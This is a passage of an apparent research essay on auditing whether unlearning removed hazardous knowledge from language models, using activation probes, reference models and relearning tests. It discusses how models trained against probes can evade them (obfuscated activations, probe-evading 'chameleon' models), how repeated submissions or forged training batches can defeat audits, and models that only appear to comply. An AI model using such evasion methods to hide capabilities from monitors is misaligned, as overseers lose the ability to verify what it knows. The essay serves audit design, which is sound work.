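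The decoder term in PARS penalises general language ability as well as knowledge of the forget set. A model that never saw a news article can still predict many of its words from grammar and general knowledge. Driving the decoder to chance would therefore make it less accurate than it would be on a model that had never seen the article.

Reisizadeh and colleagues built PARS on NPO, so NPO is the natural comparison. Lower numbers in the table mean better forgetting, except in the rows on retained material.

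| Test | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, answers that imply the true one | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, the same after relearning | not tested | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU, leakage over 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU, retained questions | 30.9 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| MUSE news, overlap with the articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MUSE news, the same after relearning | not tested | 41.5 | 26.8 |
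| MUSE news, questions about the articles | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE news, the same after relearning | not tested | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE news, leakage over 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |
| MUSE news, retained questions | 55.2 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

The paper's introduction claims stronger results than its published scores show. It reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, where the table shows a score of 13.0, and an 82.7% cut in leakage over repeated samples, where the table shows a cut of about 13%. On MUSE, it reports that PARS reduced relearned overlap by 61% and relearned answers by 19% compared with SAM, an extension of NPO designed to resist relearning, but the published scores give reductions of 35% and 10%.

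A low decoder score would be weak evidence for PARS because PARS was trained to optimise that score. Stronger evidence comes from tests that were not used in training.

Relearning on MUSE provides the best support. After 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, the PARS model reproduced much less of the news articles than the NPO and SAM models did. But two other methods, SimNPO and gradient ascent with a retain loss, rose to scores of 78.9 and 73.2, well above the original model's 56.3, so the relearning must have taught them some of the text. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of PARS's score of 26.8 came from old knowledge. Its lower score could also mean that the model was harder to train on such text.

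On TOFU, PARS and NPO both ended at 20.4 after relearning, though PARS had started lower. Its advantage before relearning may therefore have been mostly suppression.

PARS did better than the other methods under repeated sampling, clearly on MUSE but only slightly on TOFU. The TOFU result is hard to interpret because the RMU model scored 96.7, higher than the original model, which knew the answers. A model that gives varied answers may give the correct one by chance in 64 attempts. PARS also did slightly better than the other methods against adversarial prompts, though on MUSE its lead over SAM was only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

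PARS's result on the TOFU membership test may be a failure, although Reisizadeh and colleagues count it as another success. The test compares each token's log-probability with the mean and standard deviation across the vocabulary, then averages the lowest 40% of token scores. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. A score that low looks like over-unlearning of the kind Kaleem's suppressed models showed.

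PARS probably removed some information about the news articles, or at least buried it more deeply than NPO did. The evidence on TOFU is weaker. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not apply PARS to WMDP, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

### When a fresh probe can still read the property

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) compared frozen and updated probes more directly, but aimed to improve behaviour instead of removing knowledge. It used probes as the only training signal for making models less harmful or more honest. The harmlessness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused requests. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

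The harmfulness probes were trained on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a publicly available AI safety dataset. The honesty probes were trained on honest and deceptive answers from Liars' Bench. At each step of the model's training, it wrote its own answers, and the loss pushed its activations on those answers towards the side of the probe that indicated harmless or honest text. Another term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used a group of 16 nonlinear probes.

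When models were trained against frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness on a separate test stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and benign answers had both shifted in the same direction, onto the side the probe classified as benign. The two kinds of answer remained separable, but the probe's fixed threshold no longer fell between them. A uniform shift like this would leave the frozen probe's AUROC unchanged, so an auditor who only counted alarms would miss the information still in the ranking of the probe's scores.

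Updating the probes after each step changed the model's behaviour. Harmfulness fell substantially, and honesty on a test that pressures the model to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. General abilities changed little. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow the activations, so an old probe may have little in common with a current one.

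The improved harmlessness scores don't reflect the training's side effects. The models almost never refused openly. Instead, they reinterpreted requests (a question about a bomb became a recipe for a dish), produced text that only appeared to comply, or wrote gibberish, which made up a large share of Mistral's answers. The honesty training had no such side effects.

The researchers then trained new linear probes from scratch on the finished models. The table gives the AUROC for harmfulness at the best layer.

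| Trained against | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Each figure comes from 250 harmful and 250 benign examples, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so the small drops may be noise. The new honesty probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Training against a probe made that probe useless in the frozen runs, but did not stop a new one from working.

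The new probes classified answers from a fixed dataset, so they may detect whether a model recognises harmful text rather than whether it is inclined to write it. The scores support this reading, because they were the same for models trained against frozen probes, which still behaved harmfully, as for models trained against updated probes, which had largely stopped. A new probe of this kind can flag a harmful answer when one appears, but its AUROC doesn't measure the model's tendency to produce such answers.

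The wording of the texts may also account for part of the score. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, flattery and bias, and found that AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points after the researchers filtered out passages that revealed the behaviour. On the pressure test for honesty, the original model's probe had an AUROC of only 0.73, and new probes scored 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

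The study's clearest lesson for an audit of unlearning is that a score from a probe used in training, or fitted before it, is weak evidence until someone has fitted a new probe. The results also suggest that training against updated linear probes doesn't by itself make a property unreadable. That was an advantage here, but it would be a failure for a method such as PARS, which aims to leave nothing a new probe could detect.

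### Concealment from monitors

Other studies have put models under stronger pressure to escape probes. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that models can keep behaving harmfully while probes on their activations miss it, although some probe designs resist better than others. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models that learn to evade probes in training can also evade probes they never encountered there. However, *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a deception detector can also leave a model honest.

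All three studies concern monitors of behaviour, and none tests whether a probe can find unlearned knowledge, so applying their results to such probes is an inference. Hiding knowledge might reduce a model's performance less than hiding harmful behaviour does. A model that behaves harmfully has to compute the harmful output while it hides the signs, and Bailey and colleagues found that evading monitors reduced performance on a complex task. A model that merely stores a fact about a virus does not have to use it during the audit. However, an auditor of knowledge can also use Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which does not depend on reading the activations.

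PARS is the closest to a direct test, because it trains the model against probes that read the text it is supposed to forget. To settle the question, researchers would need to teach a model invented facts and make it unlearn them with a probe in the training objective. They would then need to compare it with a reference model, using new probes of several kinds and relearning on independent facts.

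## What an internal audit of ignorance can establish

A developer that says a model lacks some hazardous knowledge could mean several things. The table lists five possible claims, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What probes can add |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not answer | Exam scores, including on reworded and adversarial prompts | Nothing |
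| A named reader finds nothing | That reader's scores, with its layers, prompts and controls | They can establish the claim |
| The model matches a reference model | The same tests on at least one model trained without the data | One part of the comparison |
| The knowledge does not return under a stated amount of training | Relearning tests, with the data and settings reported | Indirect evidence at most |
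| The model never learned it | Records of all the data used in training | Evidence against the claim, never proof of it |

Probes can establish only a narrow claim about what a specified method can read from the activations. For example, "No logistic probe trained on 600 questions scored above 30% at any of 32 layers" is specific enough for someone else to check. No finite set of probes can show that the activations contain no trace of an answer, because another method might find one.

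A developer that claims its model matches a reference model has to say how small a difference counts as a match. A test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one, since two probes scored on half of WMDP's biology questions can differ by several points by chance. The pass mark should also come from the reference model. Cosma and Finke passed a network if a membership inference attack on it was right between 45% and 55% of the time. On a dataset of German credit records, the reference networks failed because the attack was right 70% of the time, although they had never seen the forget set. That set had only ten records, so a few unusual ones could have caused this.

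The last two claims in the table do not always go together. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, and largely kept their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed viral families restored the lost performance, and even for the largest models this cost about $80 in computing time.

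A developer could therefore truthfully say that a model never learned something and still release a model that can easily learn it. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing weights openly, as *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the British AI Security Institute's summary of the study, reports. For an open release, how easily the model can be taught the material matters at least as much as whether it ever had it.

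Moonshot's October 2026 statement about Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker than all five claims. After Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, the model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the uncut version. Its failure rate doubled, but it kept 83% of the uncut version's improvement over Kimi K3. Constantin reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. These figures support a claim that K3.1 Pro is less able than another open model, but they don't suggest that it is ignorant. No probe is needed to find its hacking skill, because the model displays it openly on the test.

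### Why a clean result is weaker than a positive one

If a probe picks the right answers to new questions more often than both a text-only classifier and the same kind of probe on a reference model, the unlearned model almost certainly retains some information, even if every other probe finds nothing. When no probe finds anything, the strength of the evidence that the knowledge is gone depends on how reliably the test detects knowledge that is present.

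Two numbers describe that power. Sensitivity is the share of models with residual knowledge that the test flags, and specificity is the share of models without it that the test clears. If p is the probability of residual knowledge before the test, then after a clean result it is

p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

If 100 of 200 unlearned models still have the knowledge, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will wrongly clear 10 of those 100 and rightly clear 90 of the others. Of the 100 models it clears, 10 still have the knowledge, so a cleared model has a 10% chance of having it.

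Now suppose the developers trained all 200 models against similar probes, which cut the test's sensitivity to 30%. The test now clears 70 of the models that have the knowledge, along with the same 90 that don't. A clean report looks the same to the auditor as before, but it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because 70 of the 160 cleared models (44%) have it.

The starting probability matters too. Many unlearning methods leave knowledge behind, so an auditor might reasonably start from 80% instead of 50%.

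| Sensitivity | Risk after a clean result, starting from 50% | Risk after a clean result, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 31% |
| 60% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 44% | 76% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the test flags models with and without the knowledge equally often, so a clean result provides no information. The 30% figure is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured how far training against probes lowers the probes' sensitivity to unlearned knowledge.

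Lower sensitivity weakens a positive result less than a negative one. Suppose 100 models have the knowledge and 100 don't, and the test wrongly flags 10 of those that don't. At 90% sensitivity, it also flags 90 models that have the knowledge, so 90% of flags are correct. At 30% sensitivity, it flags only 30 of them, but 75% of flags are still correct.

Using several probes helps only if they miss different things. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of holding hazardous knowledge, and an auditor tests it with three probes, each with 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model passes only if all three find nothing. If the probes' errors are independent, a model that passes still has a 32% chance of holding hazardous knowledge. If all three always give the same verdict, the chance is 44%, the same as with one probe. Three linear probes on neighbouring layers are probably closer to the second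 case.

### Designing the audit

The auditor should fit new probes on the exact weights that the developer will release or deploy. Duan's results show that ordinary fine-tuning can make an old probe miss information that a new one finds. If the developer compresses the model or fine-tunes it again after the audit, the auditor should repeat at least part of the audit.

The developer can reasonably know the audit's subjects and pass mark in advance, but should not know its questions or which layers, token positions or kinds of probe the auditor will use. WMDP's questions are public, so a developer could add them to the forget set and remove little else from the model.

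Withheld questions are expensive because experts have to write them, but the auditor may not need many to train a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with only 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Adding hundreds or more negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Exam questions come with several wrong answers for each right one, and these can serve as extra negative examples. Spam is a much easier concept than the correctness of a technical fact, though, so the auditor may need more positive examples than Tyagi and Heimersheim did. The auditor would also need hundreds of questions to score the probe accurately.

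To estimate sensitivity, the auditor can give the developer many harmless invented facts, such as the diets of imaginary beetles, to mix into the training data. The developer later unlearns some of them with exactly the procedure it uses on the hazardous material, including any probe in the training objective. The auditor then checks how often the readers find the answers. As a control, the auditor also tests the readers on invented facts it never gave the developer. If a reader appears to find those too, its specificity is poor.

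If an audit fails to find a planted fact, either the audit missed it or unlearning removed it. The auditor therefore needs some cases where the fact is certainly present. Kaleem produced such cases by freezing the lower layers during unlearning. Retraining the model on some of the planted facts can also show whether the others survive. The facts should be planted during the main training run, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove. They should also resemble the hazardous material closely enough that unlearning affects both in the same way.

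Even good controls leave a wide margin of error. If the readers detect 27 of 30 sets of planted facts known to be present, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. If the true sensitivity were 74%, the risk that hazardous knowledge remains after a clean result would be 22% instead of 10%, again starting from even odds.

A reference model shows what score to expect from a model that never saw the data. An audit needs different kinds of reader because each misses some knowledge. With RMU, for example, trained decoders recovered more than linear probes had. A relearning test checks for knowledge that none of the readers can recover.

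The auditor also needs records of how the developer used internal readers, to decide which readers to discount and which kind of training pressure to apply to the planted facts. A developer optimizes for a low probe score when it puts the probe in the loss function, and also when it trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the lowest score. Neither is evidence of cheating, since the developer may have had good reasons to use the probe.

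### Rounding errors

The same model can produce slightly different activations on different computers, because processors round numbers and the rounding depends on the numerical precision and how many texts they handle at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured whether this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify sentiment or detect spam, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each probe under other settings.

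For probes that read a fixed prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts flipped. An audit that uses prewritten questions and answers relies on this kind of probe. Its sampling error will usually be much larger than this change in accuracy, since the standard error for the biology questions in Li and colleagues' probing test was 1.7 points.

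Probes applied to text the model had written were less stable. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, mostly because rounding had changed the model's choice of words. Verdicts flipped in 12.9% of cases where the generated text differed and in at most 0.15% where it matched. The flips went in both directions about equally often and mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by only 0.31 points. An auditor who probes written answers should save the text and run every probe on the same copy.

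Khatri found 32-bit precision safest for audits. At that precision, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. In one 16-bit format, Gemma-3-4B's activations were too large to represent and became invalid, so an auditor should check for invalid values before concluding that a probe found nothing. Probes for residual knowledge could be more sensitive to rounding than the ones in the study, because a weak signal leaves more examples close to the decision boundary.

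### When a secret test wears out

A withheld test loses value with use, even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a developer produces ten versions of a model, all of which retain the knowledge, and submits each to a test with 90% sensitivity. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The developer can then release that version with a clean report. Detailed feedback makes the problem worse, because scores for each subject or layer show the developer what to change.

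The usual response is to renew the test for each attempt by drawing new questions from a large bank, fitting new probes and varying the readers. This stops the developer from adapting to particular questions, but a developer who makes ten attempts still has ten chances to pass. The auditor should therefore also limit the number of attempts or require a stronger result after each failure. To keep the chance of a lucky pass below 10% over ten attempts, each test would need a sensitivity of about 99%.

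New questions must also detect knowledge as well as the old ones, which the auditor can check with planted facts. Having a language model write them would be cheaper but risky. When Tyagi and Heimersheim used a model to double their positive examples, the probes improved about as much as with twice the real data. But with ten or twenty times as many generated examples, the probes got worse, apparently because they learned the generator's style.

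Replacing the questions with new ones doesn't help if a developer has found a way to defeat linear probes in general. The auditor would then need either a different method of reading the model's activations or a relearning test, which is a good reason to use both from the start.

Details of a test can also leak into the training data of later models. Cam (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that laboratories should consider filtering out information about specific evaluations and oversight mechanisms. Cam is mainly concerned with models that reason about how their developers train and test them, and says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. For an audit of knowledge, the more immediate danger is that a later model could learn the leaked questions along with their answers, so that its score would no longer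 reflect what it knew about the rest of the subject.

### Why the weights cannot reveal their own history

Even a perfect test of the final weights could not prove that a model never trained on some material. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, base this argument on the fact that different datasets can produce the same model. In ordinary training, each step uses a small batch of examples:

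new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the batch

Each example's gradient is the change it contributes to the update, and η sets the size of the step. For a single weight, a batch might contain one forget-set document with a gradient of 3 and one harmless document with a gradient of 1, which average to 2. Two harmless documents with gradients of 1.5 and 2.5 have the same average, so a step on either batch would change the weight by the same amount.

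Thudi and colleagues call such a substitution forging, and report that it is possible on standard models and datasets. If a developer can replace every batch that contained the removed data, it can present the original model, unchanged, as one that never saw that data. An auditor can recompute each step from the training log, but has to tolerate small errors because different hardware gives slightly different results, so a log with the substituted batches can pass the check.

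They argue that closeness to a retrained model's weights proves nothing about unlearning, and conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A developer can show that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny, and provide evidence that it ran the algorithm correctly. They think a promising way to supply that evidence is verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a computation ran as described.

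The argument addresses privacy cases, in which a person wants a record removed, and it applies only partly to hazardous knowledge. One record among millions may be easy to replace, but thousands of virology papers would probably be much harder to imitate with unrelated text, because together they push the weights towards facts that the unrelated text doesn't contain. Even if a developer produced identical weights from harmless documents, the model would know just as much virology. Preventing misuse depends more on what the model knows than on where it learned it, so probes and relearning tests remain relevant.

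The argument is strongest against the claim that a model never learned the material. Two models with identical weights produce identical activations on the same prompt, apart from rounding, so no probe can distinguish two training histories that led to the same weights. Only records can support a claim about training history, and the auditor has to judge whether to trust them. Those records would need to cover the filter's rules, the documents it removed, and the data the developer actually used. Forging them requires knowing which updates to imitate, so it would be harder if the developer deposited fingerprints of each batch with a third party during training.

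The records also have to go back to the start of training. For example, a complete record of the post-training that Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3.1 Pro would not show what K3 had already learned. The records should cover text written by other models too, because it can add hazardous facts to a dataset whose original documents contain none.

### Who has carried out such an audit

A brief search found no such audit published by a laboratory or government institute, though one may exist. The closest government work is the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2026. It filters training data, tests how easily the lost ability returns, and checks whether performance on non-viral proteins suffers. Its models predict protein sequences, so it does not show how well an auditor could find hidden answers in a language model.

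Government tests of commercial models have measured behaviour. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Such a test works well for finding out what a model can do, but a low score would not show whether the model was ignorant or concealing its ability.

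GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists pre-training data filtering and pre-deployment evaluations among five current safeguard practices. An internal audit would connect these two practices by testing whether filtering or unlearning had worked before a developer relied on it to justify a release. GovAI also lists a September 2026 paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which argues that embedded assessments let assessors look more deeply at risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Checking training records, for example, requires this kind of access.

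Outsiders could already run parts of the audit, including new probes, several kinds of reader and relearning tests, on any model with public weights. They could not plant facts in a finished training run, and they would need the developer to supply the training records and probably a reference model. A developer that wants a credible audit therefore has to prepare for it before training begins.
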